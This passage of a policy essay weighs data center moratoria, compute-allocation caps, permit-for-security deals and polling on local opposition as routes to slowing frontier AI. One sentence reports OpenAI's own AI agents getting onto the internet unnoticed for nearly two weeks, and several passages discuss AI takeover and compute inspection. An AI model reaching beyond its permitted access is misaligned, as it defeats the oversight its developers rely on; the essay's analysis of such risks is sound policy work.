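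In all these rows, companies are assumed to return to their old behavior after a year. Larsen and colleagues point out that governments might keep a restriction in place or lift it gradually, in which case the jump might never happen.

### Public use and research compete for the same chips

Masley thinks limits on construction mainly reduce the public's use of AI and leave the most dangerous training runs almost unaffected. Whether he is right depends on how a company divides its chips, which outsiders seldom know. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a hypothetical example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on making its models more capable and 19% on serving customers.

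If construction delays leave that company with 10% less computing power than it planned, it can protect its research completely only by cutting service to customers by more than half. Cutting everything equally would take a tenth of the computing power planned for research. Most companies would probably choose something in between, because customers pay for the chips. Masley is likely right that the public would suffer first, but a large enough shortage would affect research too.

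Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and move chips from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In a hypothetical example, research falls to about a fifth of the total and customers get half. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", an extreme form of takeoff, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

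*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stricter version. The government could require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

Both plans would slow research much sooner than a construction halt, which would have little effect on the supply of chips for about two years. They would also let the public keep using AI and encourage companies to build data centers for customers. Someone who wants slower AI and faster construction could consistently support both plans.

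However, companies could return the chips to research almost at once if they broke the rules or a government repealed them. A data center that hasn't been built can't be switched to research. For someone who doubts that rules on AI companies will last, this is a good reason to value slower construction, even though it leaves the public worse off.

### Large campuses and inspection

Any limit on AI research needs inspectors who can find the chips, and, as Masley argues, a few enormous campuses are easier to find than many small sites. A government can see such a campus from a satellite and check how much electricity it buys. If a five-gigawatt campus were split into 50-megawatt sites, inspectors would have to visit a hundred of them.

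Obstacles to construction can encourage this kind of scattering, because local opponents object most to the biggest projects and some moratoria, like New York's, exempt small ones. For now, companies have a strong reason to keep frontier training in one place, since sending data between distant sites slows it down. They can more easily scatter the computers that serve customers. So local bans probably haven't made inspection much harder so far, but a plan that concentrated frontier training in a few zones would make it easier.

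Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, so Larsen and Dean's plan would have a company log every job, including who ran it and how many hours of chip time it used, and classify it as capabilities research or something else. An auditor could trust the totals only if the company had no unreported chips, so the number and size of the sites matter.

The advantage of large campuses will also shrink. Carlsmith warns that improvements in algorithms are hard to monitor or prevent, and that they make any computing power outside the inspectors' reach more dangerous over time. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that needs a one-gigawatt site today will need 111 megawatts in two years and, in a little over three and a half, less than the 20-megawatt threshold in Sanders's moratorium bill. Better chips would shorten that period. The most advanced models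 may still need large campuses, but a model as dangerous as today's best could be trained in a much smaller building.

### How people use the time

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argues for slowing down because at each stage of development, people have to learn how to make the next systems safe before they build them. If they don't have enough time, they fail. AI can help with that research, but it needs time too.

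In the example above, suppose safety researchers need 28 months to prepare for a model at level 81. Without a restriction, companies build it after 24 months, before the researchers are ready. A construction halt that moves the date to 30 months gives them enough time, but a halt gives them no extra time if companies then catch up completely. If the researchers need ten years, a six-month delay makes little difference unless people use it to arrange a longer one.

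Researchers also need capable models to study. Lifland and colleagues want people to have more time with such models, which can help with safety research, as long as there is a strong case that the models are safe. A year's delay before anyone has built them may therefore be worth less than a year spent working with them. Construction delays are a poor way to gain that time, because nobody can schedule a zoning dispute for when AI progress begins to accelerate.

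Unlike accidental delay, the limit Pachocki proposed would end only after progress on safety. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that companies under such a limit might rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or spend the time finding better training methods.

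Leicht, who opposed a pause in the spring, drew a similar distinction in November. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he still called it a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position. But he was more open to "pacing", which means going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. Friction doesn't allow that choice, because delays such as grid queues don't change in response to test results.

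Larsen and Dean think even the extra year from their proposal would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to set up more lasting controls, such as an international agreement. An accidental delay of a few months from slower construction could help in the same way, but only if governments were already working on those controls.

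## Whether faster permits can be exchanged for security and safety commitments

A government can offer faster permits to data center developers who agree to protect their models from theft or let the government test them. Supporters of fast construction would get data centers sooner, and safety advocates would get duties that accidental delays don't impose and Congress has not made law. The Institute for Progress proposed special compute zones based on this kind of trade because it thought companies would otherwise spend too little on security. President Biden ordered a version of the trade in January 2025, but President Trump revoked the order six months later, before the Energy Department had invited any bids.

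### What a developer would pay for speed

A developer will accept security duties in exchange for faster permits only if the duties cost less than the time saved is worth. The Carnegie Endowment's estimates for a 100-megawatt data center imply that opening a one-gigawatt site a year late would cost about $5.4 billion, if the loss grows in proportion to size. If a developer can open such a site in three years on private land or in two on land the government offers, it should be willing to accept duties that cost up to $5.4 billion. If background checks and hardware inspections add nine months, the offer saves only three months, and the developer should accept no more than about $1.35 billion in costs. If gas turbines won't arrive for three years at either site, the government's land saves no time and the offer is worth nothing to the developer.

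The commitments a developer will accept therefore depend on how long it would wait without the deal. This is awkward for the abundance movement. If Congress gave every developer fast permits, the wait on private land might also fall to two years, and no developer would accept extra duties to save time. The government can exchange faster permits for commitments only while ordinary approvals stay slow, at least for data centers. It might even be tempted to add delays so that it can demand commitments in return for removing them.

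The government also has to control the delay it offers to remove. It can speed up its own environmental reviews, but it doesn't control the supply of turbines or a county's zoning decisions. It has more leverage when it owns the land, because it can choose its tenant and write conditions into the lease, whereas a permitting agency usually has to approve an application that complies with the law.

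Another problem is that the developer gets its faster permit at the start but must keep its commitments for as long as the data center runs. Once the site is open, the government can't take back the time saved, so it needs a penalty it can impose later, such as ending the lease or reclaiming a subsidy.

### How well AI companies protect their models

RAND's 2024 study is still the best-known public assessment of AI companies' security. In it, RAND doubted that the companies would invest enough to protect their model weights. It defined five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable governments.

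That study is more than two years old, and outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed because companies keep the details of their defenses secret. Events in 2026 suggest that the problem remains. Anthropic recently delayed training partly to secure its weights, so it probably didn't think its defenses were already good enough. OpenAI reportedly took nearly two weeks to notice that its own AI agents had got onto the internet. Detecting a foreign intelligence service is a different task, but it is probably at least as hard.

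A permit condition could help, but a permit applies to one building. A company copies its model weights to many buildings to serve customers, so even excellent security at one site does not protect the copies at others.

### Biden's conditions for federal land

Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) six days before he left office. The order required the secretaries of defense and energy each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier data centers. The secretaries were to announce the winning bids by the end of June 2025, and the data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

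Bidders would normally have to describe the frontier training they planned to do and the security they proposed. The secretaries would then write several duties into the leases, including these:

- The company would follow government standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which would cover model weights as well as buildings and equipment.
- The data center's owner or operator would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body that later became CAISI, to help it evaluate models for national security and other significant risks.
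- The company would report who was investing in the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the secretaries objected to on national security grounds.

The security duty covered weights that a company developed, used or stored at the site. A strict official could have applied it to a model trained there and later copied elsewhere, which would have addressed part of the problem of multiple copies.

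The duties had gaps. Officials were to choose the security standards from those already available, and might have chosen ones that would not stop a foreign intelligence service. The testing agreement was for "collaborative" work, and the AI Safety Institute could not block a model that did badly in the tests. The secretaries were also required to impose the terms only as far as they judged them consistent with their legal powers and with national defense, national security or the public interest.

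Under Biden's order, developers also had to meet many conditions unrelated to security. They had to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, plan to offer spare computing power to startups, and buy some American-made chips or help a new supplier qualify. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. That would probably have been the hardest condition to meet by 2027, because gas was the most practical source of new power in the short term. Developers will accept only so much burden in exchange for a year's head start, so each added condition leaves less room for security requirements.

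### What Trump's order kept

On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), published in the Federal Register. He kept the plan to offer federal land to developers but dropped the duties to protect model weights and help test models.

Almost any large AI data center qualifies for help under the new order. A project is eligible if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or has a commitment to spend $500 million, and a cabinet secretary can designate others. The order calls for loans, grants and tax incentives, more exemptions from detailed environmental review, and faster permits under the air, water and endangered species laws.

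Trump's order also gives developers, without conditions, access to federal loans that don't have to wait for a full environmental review. The Institute for Progress had wanted to offer such loans in exchange for better security. Under the order, agencies presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger any review under the National Environmental Policy Act.

The remaining security language is general. Agencies must offer financial support in a way "consistent with the protection of national security", and leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations". An official could use these phrases to ask for better protection of weights, but the order does not require it. Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models does not require it either, because that testing is voluntary.

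### The Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. The day after Trump's order, it selected four of them, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a history of nuclear work.

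The first invitation, for Idaho, shows how little speed the department could offer. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* explains that the department had up to 100,000 acres available and promised to apply exemptions from detailed environmental review "liberally". But developers had to find their own electricity, water rights and fiber-optic connections. Electricity is usually the main cause of delay for a large data center, so a quick environmental review on empty land might save little time. Perkins Coie considered grid connections and transmission the largest weakness of big new power projects, and called the extent of federal fast-tracking "a critical unanswered question".

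The department judged bids on their technology, finances and plans for getting permits. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists "secure" infrastructure among the department's goals for Idaho, but neither it nor Perkins Coie mentions a requirement to protect model weights or submit models for testing. The department could still add such requirements when it negotiates each lease.

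It later added Portsmouth, a site in Ohio. The table shows what officials had reported about four of the sites by late August 2026.

| Site | Chosen developer | Planned data center | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | 10 GW | Lease still to be completed |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Lease still to be completed |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Chosen in July for lease talks |
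| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Bids turned down for now |

The Portsmouth plan relies on 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Under Biden's terms, those plants would have needed carbon capture to count toward the clean power requirement. In *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, a department spokesman told Pounds that officials would focus on finishing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah.

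Construction on the Paducah campus, a private investment of more than $100 billion, should finish in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Some buildings may open sooner, but Biden had wanted whole sites running by the end of 2027. Kentucky regulators must still approve the power agreement, which the federal government can't do for them.

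The Paducah announcement contains no conditions on AI security or testing and doesn't name an AI company that will use the chips. Brookfield, which will develop and operate the campus, could guard the buildings, but only the AI company can vet its own researchers or hand over a model for testing. A useful lease would have to require Brookfield to pass those duties on to its tenants.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons program, says any lease at Savannah River will be subject to "safety and security evaluations" but does not explain what they involve (NNSA, 2026). At a nuclear site, they may well concern hazards on the land and access to the grounds more than the theft of AI models.

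Both announcements do cite another commitment, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The American Public Power Association reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026, and promised to supply or buy new power for their data centers. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the pledge as industry self-commitment rather than a new legal mandate. Even so, it shows that an administration in a hurry to build will ask developers for commitments when voters care enough about an issue, in this case their power bills.

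Allsup (2026) reports in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* that by the end of November, developers still weren't getting the quick federal approvals they had hoped for. The federal government had dropped Biden's conditions but had not been able to speed up approvals much.

### Pennsylvania's GRID Standards

Pennsylvania made a more explicit trade. On May 27, 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration released the full Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards (Pennsylvania DCED, *Governor Shapiro Releases Full Governor’s Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, 2026). A developer who met them would receive a certificate that gave access to the state's fast-track permit program and tax breaks.

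In return, the developer had to make detailed promises. Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards* includes these:

- Pay for enough new generating capacity to serve the data center, part of it from clean sources that can run at any time. That part starts at 10% in 2027 and rises to 32% in 2035.
- Invest at least $250 million, create at least 200 construction jobs, and add 50 well-paid permanent jobs within four years.
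- Hold public meetings and negotiate in good faith over benefits for the local community.
- Limit water use and air pollution.

The developer also had to file a report every year to keep the certificate, so the state could withdraw benefits after the data center opened. This partly solves the problem that developers get faster permits before they have to keep their promises. The standards don't cover model security or testing. The closest requirement is to name the company that will permanently occupy the site, which could help anyone trying to find out where frontier developers keep their chips.

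Within about three months, Shapiro signed an order removing all data centers from the fast-track program, according to Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026). The state now reviews each permit application as it comes in if the developer signs a binding agreement to meet the GRID requirements, with penalties for breaking it. A developer who refuses must obtain every local approval before the state starts its review. If local approval takes a year and state review takes six months, a developer who signs can finish both in a year, while one who refuses needs a year and a half.

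Developers who sign thus now proceed at ordinary speed, while those who refuse wait longer. This strengthens the state's bargaining position, but it also means the government is creating a delay and then offering to remove it, which builders have good reason to dislike. Developers who sign still can't get a state permit until local officials agree, so the state no longer promises them a quick result.

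The order came early enough to affect most projects. Public databases listed more than 100 proposed data centers in Pennsylvania, but only 15 had applied for a permit from the state's environmental agency, and only five had all the permits needed for their first phase. Developers of the others have to accept the new process for any future applications or build in another state.

States that have asked AI developers for safety measures, such as California and New York, have mainly regulated the developers directly rather than attaching conditions to construction permits. A state has little reason to use its bargaining power over construction to improve security. Pennsylvania's own voters benefit if it demands cheaper power for residents, but most of the benefit of better-protected model weights would go to people elsewhere, while Pennsylvania would risk losing the investment. The federal government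 is better placed to exchange faster permits for security commitments because it answers to the whole country and a developer can't avoid its conditions by moving to another state.

### Whether the conditions can last

People who distrust this kind of bargain can point to what happened to Biden's. The Energy Department kept looking for sites, and only the instructions to protect weights and test models were dropped. One reason to expect this is that officials can announce a new data center but have nothing to announce when they prevent a theft. Security checks also take time, so officials who have promised speed will be tempted to waive them. Anthropic wanted both speed and security, but its July 2025 plan for faster construction was not conditional on protecting models.

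Supporters of the bargain can reply that Biden used a weak legal instrument, an order that a later president could revoke with a signature. A signed lease binds both sides, and the Energy Department expected its Idaho leases to run for at least ten years. A law would be harder still to undo. Conditions can also become stricter over time, as in Pennsylvania, where Shapiro made his requirements binding when he ended the fast track. Conditions seem to last when an organized group would notice if they were dropped, and many more people pay power bills than worry about stolen model weights.

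Even a lease offers no protection if the government won't enforce it. An administration that thinks security rules slow down American companies could overlook violations or agree to weaker terms. Requiring inspectors to report publicly would make this harder to hide, though much of what they found about a company's defenses would have to stay secret.

The government also loses bargaining power whenever it speeds up construction for everyone. In September 2026 the Trump administration moved to loosen environmental rules for data centers (Harder, *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*, 2026). The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that was awaiting a House vote in late November, would make power lines and pipelines easier to build. Its supporters argue that it would also force data centers to protect other customers from higher electricity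 bills. According to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), the bill helps data centers but is not an unqualified gift to them. Environmental critics mainly fear more data centers that run on gas (Chow, *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway'*, 2026). This argument, too, is about trading speed for lower bills and less pollution.

A safety advocate deciding whether to support such a deal has to weigh the harm from faster construction against the value of the duties it imposes and the chance that they last. If the duties would do four times as much good as the extra speed does harm, the deal is worthwhile only if they have more than a one-in-four chance of staying in force. Speeding up a single site may do little harm, since a developer that is turned down can often build elsewhere. A lease that requires strong security and independent testing,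 with penalties that Congress has written into law, could easily justify the faster construction, but a promise that the next president can cancel probably wouldn't. The Portsmouth and Paducah leases were still unfinished in late August, so the government could have asked for more then.

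## Whether opposition to data centers helps or hurts AI safety politically

Far more Americans object to data centers than worry about losing control of AI. Some safety advocates want to join the objectors because a small movement can't pass strict laws on its own. Others expect such an alliance to produce laws about water and power bills and make limits on frontier AI harder to win. Who is right depends partly on why people oppose data centers, and polls show their reasons less clearly than they show how many people are opposed.

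### How many people oppose data centers

In March 2026, 71% of American adults told Gallup that they would oppose an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant nearby, and that opposition to nuclear plants has not exceeded 63% since 2001.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put opposition at 65% in the same month. Researchers at the University of Virginia got the same result in June, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts it lower, at 61%, probably in part because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed construction, as a quarter of them did.

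The best evidence of change comes from Heatmap, an energy and climate news site that has asked the same question for a year. Opposition rose from 42% in 2025 to 71% in May 2026. By August it was 75%, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Project in question | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
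| Gallup | March 2–18 | Adults | Data center in your area to support AI | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | AI data center in your community | 65% |
| Heatmap | May 15–28 | 4,118 registered voters | Data center near where you live | 71% |
| National Security Institute | June | About 3,200 adults | Data center in your local area to support AI | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adults | New data centers in your area | 61% |
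| Heatmap, as reported by NationofChange | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | Data center near where you live | 75% |

Voters respond more favorably to data centers when a poll describes them more favorably. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about a facility that powers high-speed internet for uses such as remote work and telehealth. The question didn't mention AI, and 49% favored having one in their community while 40% opposed it. But the question also listed benefits and no costs, so the result doesn't show how much mentioning AI affects support.

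A national moratorium also has a lot of support, with 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans backing one in Heatmap's May poll. A survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners found 49% in favor and 16% opposed, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In that survey, just 8% of the people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home, so most opponents are judging data centers they have only heard about. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that many Americans are still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. Public opinion has changed a lot in a year and could change again.

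### Whether fear of AI is among the reasons

Quinnipiac's poll can't settle this, because it offered opponents only three reasons: electricity costs, water use and noise. In a follow-up survey in April, Gallup let people answer in their own words, and half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources such as water and energy.

Masley reports Gallup figures showing that 14% of opponents of a local data center mentioned negative views of AI in general and 13% mentioned specific worries about it. Some people may have mentioned both, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. If 71% of adults are opponents, roughly 10 to 19% of all adults oppose a local data center at least partly because of AI. That includes people who think AI is useless and people who fear for their jobs, so the share worried about a catastrophe must be smaller.

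Masley concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves, and the Annenberg surveys support him. Local opposition rose by 12 percentage points between spring and summer 2026, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed, from 42% to 39%. Growing fear of AI therefore can't easily explain the rise in opposition. However, people who already disliked AI may have turned against data centers because a proposed building was something they could vote against.

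Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which one version of a question mentioned that data centers power technologies such as AI and another left AI out. Support for building data centers nationally was 35% in the version that mentioned AI and about 36% overall, so mentioning AI made little difference.

Other evidence suggests, by contrast, that attitudes to data centers reflect views of AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomized experiment comparing attitudes to data centers with attitudes to warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge the whole AI industry when asked about a data center. In the institute's June survey, close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said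 that all five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced them. Fortune (2026) reports that 59% of voters in the Milltown Partners survey objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, compared with 67% who cited energy bills.

These results are compatible if people seldom think of AI first but agree that it matters when a pollster brings it up. A politician could probably make AI a bigger part of the backlash than it is now. But the AI worries people express are mostly about jobs, profits and power. In a poll reported by E&E News, 30% of respondents aged 18 to 24 named job losses as a top concern about data centers, more than named electricity. In a 2025 poll by the organization Seismic, extinction ranked last among AI worries in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

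### The case for an alliance

The Transformer essay argues that safety advocates need public support to get the laws they want. A March protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, had reported raising more than $75 million.

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with other constituencies. He expects Congress to act on AI in any case, and thinks the groups that organize will shape the law. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, wants to reach people through what already bothers them, including their children's use of chatbots and the data center behind the school.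 On this view, people already resent losing control to a few companies, and losing control to a machine is an extension of that.

Leicht argues that safety advocates would lose the provisions they most need when such a coalition bargains over a bill. Transformer replies that the public already ranks extinction last among its concerns, so the issue may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. That is a good reply if influence comes from public opinion. But Leicht thinks the movement's main assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular campaign could damage both.

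Some supporters of an alliance propose using fewer resources by helping a friendly county commissioner write a data center ban, then asking for a clause that forbids companies to offer untested AI models in the county. They expect a legal fight over the clause and would welcome it, because people would start asking what an untested model is. Even a failed ballot measure could spread the idea. But a clause that exceeds the county's powers would give developers another reason to sue, and neighbors who only wanted to stop a building might resent whoever added it.

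Allying with opponents of data centers also makes safety advocates easier to believe. In the LessWrong post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, less_raichu complains that the two best-known people who warn about AI both run AI companies. When a stranger says that AI might kill everyone but opposes a moratorium on data centers, listeners suspect that he is another executive exaggerating the power of his product. Hauser told safety advocates that their fears should make them accept a crude measure, and less_raichu thinks the public already believes this and distrusts people who don't.

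Commenters on the post objected that someone can reject a moratorium and still want strict rules for AI companies. One suggested that most listeners see a ban on new data centers as a small step toward banning dangerous AI, so an expert who calls it irrelevant seems not to want the larger ban either. The commenter admitted this was only an intuition about crowds. A survey experiment could test it by varying whether a speaker who warns of extinction supports or opposes a moratorium, then asking people whether they believe the speaker.

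### What would satisfy the neighbors

People who oppose a data center because of its noise or water use get what they want if the developer moves it to the next county. Safety advocates gain almost nothing from the move, and it slightly harms their cause if the new site is harder to inspect.

Developers can also win neighbors over with money. The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% wanted more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. The Carnegie Endowment's estimates imply that a one-gigawatt data center loses about that much value in 16 days of delay. People's answers to hypothetical offers are unreliable, and $10,000 would win over only about half of that group. Still, if these answers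 are even roughly right, a company facing a year's delay could afford to buy off much of the opposition with a deal that need not mention AI safety.

### Moderates and the radical flank effect

A movement's extremists can help its moderates, which political scientists and sociologists call the radical flank effect. If one group demands a total ban, a politician who proposes a mild rule looks reasonable by comparison and may get it passed. On this theory, a moratorium bill with no chance of passing could still help by making mandatory testing of AI models look like a compromise.

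Leicht thinks the effect fails here because it requires moderates who share the radicals' broad goals but want gentler means, and he sees none. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked its premise, and within hours moderates had called it "idiocy" and "China First". Senator Elissa Slotkin's own AI proposal seemed to Leicht to address different problems.

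He also thinks a watered-down version would be worse than nothing, because a moderate who borrowed from the moratorium's supporters would probably take their popular arguments about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk. Climate activists, by contrast, can welcome almost any policy that cuts emissions, even a weak one.

Leicht expects moderates to gain from denouncing the moratorium. A senator who wants to regulate AI without seeming hostile to technology can easily show this by condemning the moratorium. The bill's supporters come from the left and right edges of Congress, and earlier causes that united Sanders with the Republican Josh Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, made no progress. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a coalition without the center can't pass one.

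Events since then have only partly supported this argument. Governor Hochul of New York signaled in the spring that she opposed a broad moratorium, then ordered one in July. Governor Abbott of Texas also changed his position. Some state officials who had been unenthusiastic about a halt thus decided that joining the opposition was safer than condemning it. But both governors' orders dealt with permits and the power grid, not AI models, which fits Leicht's expectation that moderates would leave catastrophic risk aside.

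In Washington, moderate AI proposals did follow the moratorium bill. By early June the White House, which had favored deregulation, was seeking early access to new models, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had released their plan for independent audits. The radical flank effect would produce this order of events, but so would growing alarm about the models. Masley mentions that the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models because of their cybersecurity capabilities. Officials worried about those capabilities had reason to support testing even if Sanders hadn't made it look moderate by comparison.

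The fear that opposing data centers will turn AI safety into a partisan cause has less support so far. In Gallup's poll, majorities of both parties oppose a local data center, though 56% of Democrats are strongly opposed compared with 39% of Republicans. AI safety is at greater risk of being seen as an environmental cause, since opponents mostly cite water and the environment as their reasons. A legislator who hears about data centers mostly from environmental groups may assume AI safety is one of their issues.

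### Whether a construction ban crowds out rules for models

Masley asks readers to imagine an election between a candidate who wants strict regulation of AI companies to prevent catastrophes and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects voters would see the second candidate as tougher on AI. A politician could then support a state moratorium and take credit for acting on AI without regulating the most dangerous models. A legislator who later proposed testing those models would have to ask for a second AI bill from colleagues who thought they had already dealt with the subject.

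He says he doesn't know whether this will happen, and the public might get both kinds of law. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. In the Annenberg surveys, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as before the jump in opposition to data centers. If the backlash were satisfying the demand for regulation, that share should have started to fall. Sanders also went on to seek a ban on superintelligence after his moratorium bill.

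However, legislators have time to act on fewer issues than voters can care about. A committee that spends a session on data center water permits may have no time left for model testing, even if its constituents want both. The Annenberg result can't rule out this possibility.

### Claims about water

Masley's most personal objection is that safety advocates should never repeat a claim they know to be false just because it turns people against AI companies.

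Among the examples he gives are these:

- A *New York Times* headline said that people's taps ran dry when Meta built next door. The story concerned the construction of the data center, but Masley thinks nearly every hurried reader would blame the water it uses in normal operation.
- Politicians have repeated that data centers raised electricity bills by 267%. The number came from the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed, and not from anyone's household bill.
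- Many people believe that every question to a chatbot uses up a bottle of water.

He accepts that some complaints are valid, and counts the air pollution from xAI's Memphis site among the worst real problems any data center has caused in recent years.

The argument for honesty is that the safety movement's main claim sounds strange and is hard to check. Few people can assess whether an AI system might one day escape human control, so they have to judge the person who warns them. If that person has misled them about something they can check, such as water use, they have good reason to ignore the larger warning. Masley compares the situation to the 1930s, when someone who understood that nuclear weapons were possible would have needed a society able to argue carefully about them. Any side that won converts by trickery would have made careful argument harder.

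Masley adds that when a movement must make difficult judgments under great uncertainty, it doesn't want members who joined because of a bad statistic and won't question it. False claims can also keep people from learning what AI can do. He has met many people who refuse to try a chatbot for environmental reasons, and he thinks watching the models improve is the easiest way to start taking AI's risks seriously.

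The polls give mixed support to that last point. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of frequent AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Neither result shows cause and effect.

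Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false water claims, and he says nobody in the movement has asked him to stop correcting them. His argument therefore rules out joining the backlash by spreading false claims, but it leaves other ways of joining open. An advocate can tell a town meeting that the water figures are wrong and still support the town's moratorium because it might slow AI. Residents may find such an ally less useful, but they would have no reason to feel tricked later.

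### The left's case against the abundance movement

Safety advocates who favor fast construction have a different problem with allies, because parts of the left accuse the abundance movement of serving AI companies. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* cites the movement's personnel and funding ties to the industry. Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman, lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle before she launched a group aligned with the movement. One sponsor of the 2025 abundance conference was Chamber of Progress, a trade association that Google, Amazon and OpenAI help fund. Inclusive Abundance named AI as one of five core policy areas in a report that left out public transit.

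Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. For example, the article credits Patrick Collison with half of the $120 million abundance fund, but the fund's announcement named him as only one of several donors to that half.

The New Republic also argues that although abundance writers blame procedure for America's failure to build, companies are building huge data centers very quickly. In Memphis, xAI started operating its data center without going through the permitting process, possibly illegally, and more than a dozen local officials signed nondisclosure agreements. The procedures the movement wants to weaken, such as public meetings and lawsuits, are the main ones communities use against such projects. The article adds that data center developers are now outbidding home builders for land, which harms the movement's original cause.

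The Revolving Door Project similarly argues that, in energy, looser environmental laws mostly help technology and fossil fuel companies. It quotes the writer JS Tan's view that America has lost the capacity "to build for the public". It would rather strengthen the substance of laws such as the Clean Air Act and have the government build renewable power itself.

People in the abundance movement have given at least two replies. One is Trembath's claim that the movement grew from the bottom up. Another comes from Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference and recalled that when asked about the movement's position on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." Austin Ahlman of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told him that this was nowhere near the current reality. The New Republic concedes that abundance thinking doesn't require enthusiasm for AI and that Derek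 Thompson has written about the technology's downsides.

The charge fits some groups much better than others. The Abundance Institute encouraged the White House to override all state regulation of AI by executive order. The Institute for Progress wanted companies to accept strict security requirements in return for faster permits. Fast data center construction doesn't refute the claim that procedure blocks housing, because a company that would lose billions of dollars from a year's delay can pay for lawyers and its own gas plant, while the developer of a small apartment building can't. An abundance supporter could accept that point and ask for procedural relief for apartments first.

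Either choice of allies in this dispute would hurt safety advocates' standing with the other side. Effective altruists already have trouble with both. A former Biden official told Politico, in a remark that Transformer repeats, that Silicon Valley places them close to Elizabeth Warren while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Safety advocates would confirm the left's suspicion if they lobbied for special compute zones, and Silicon Valley's if they campaigned for a moratorium.

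### The November 2026 elections

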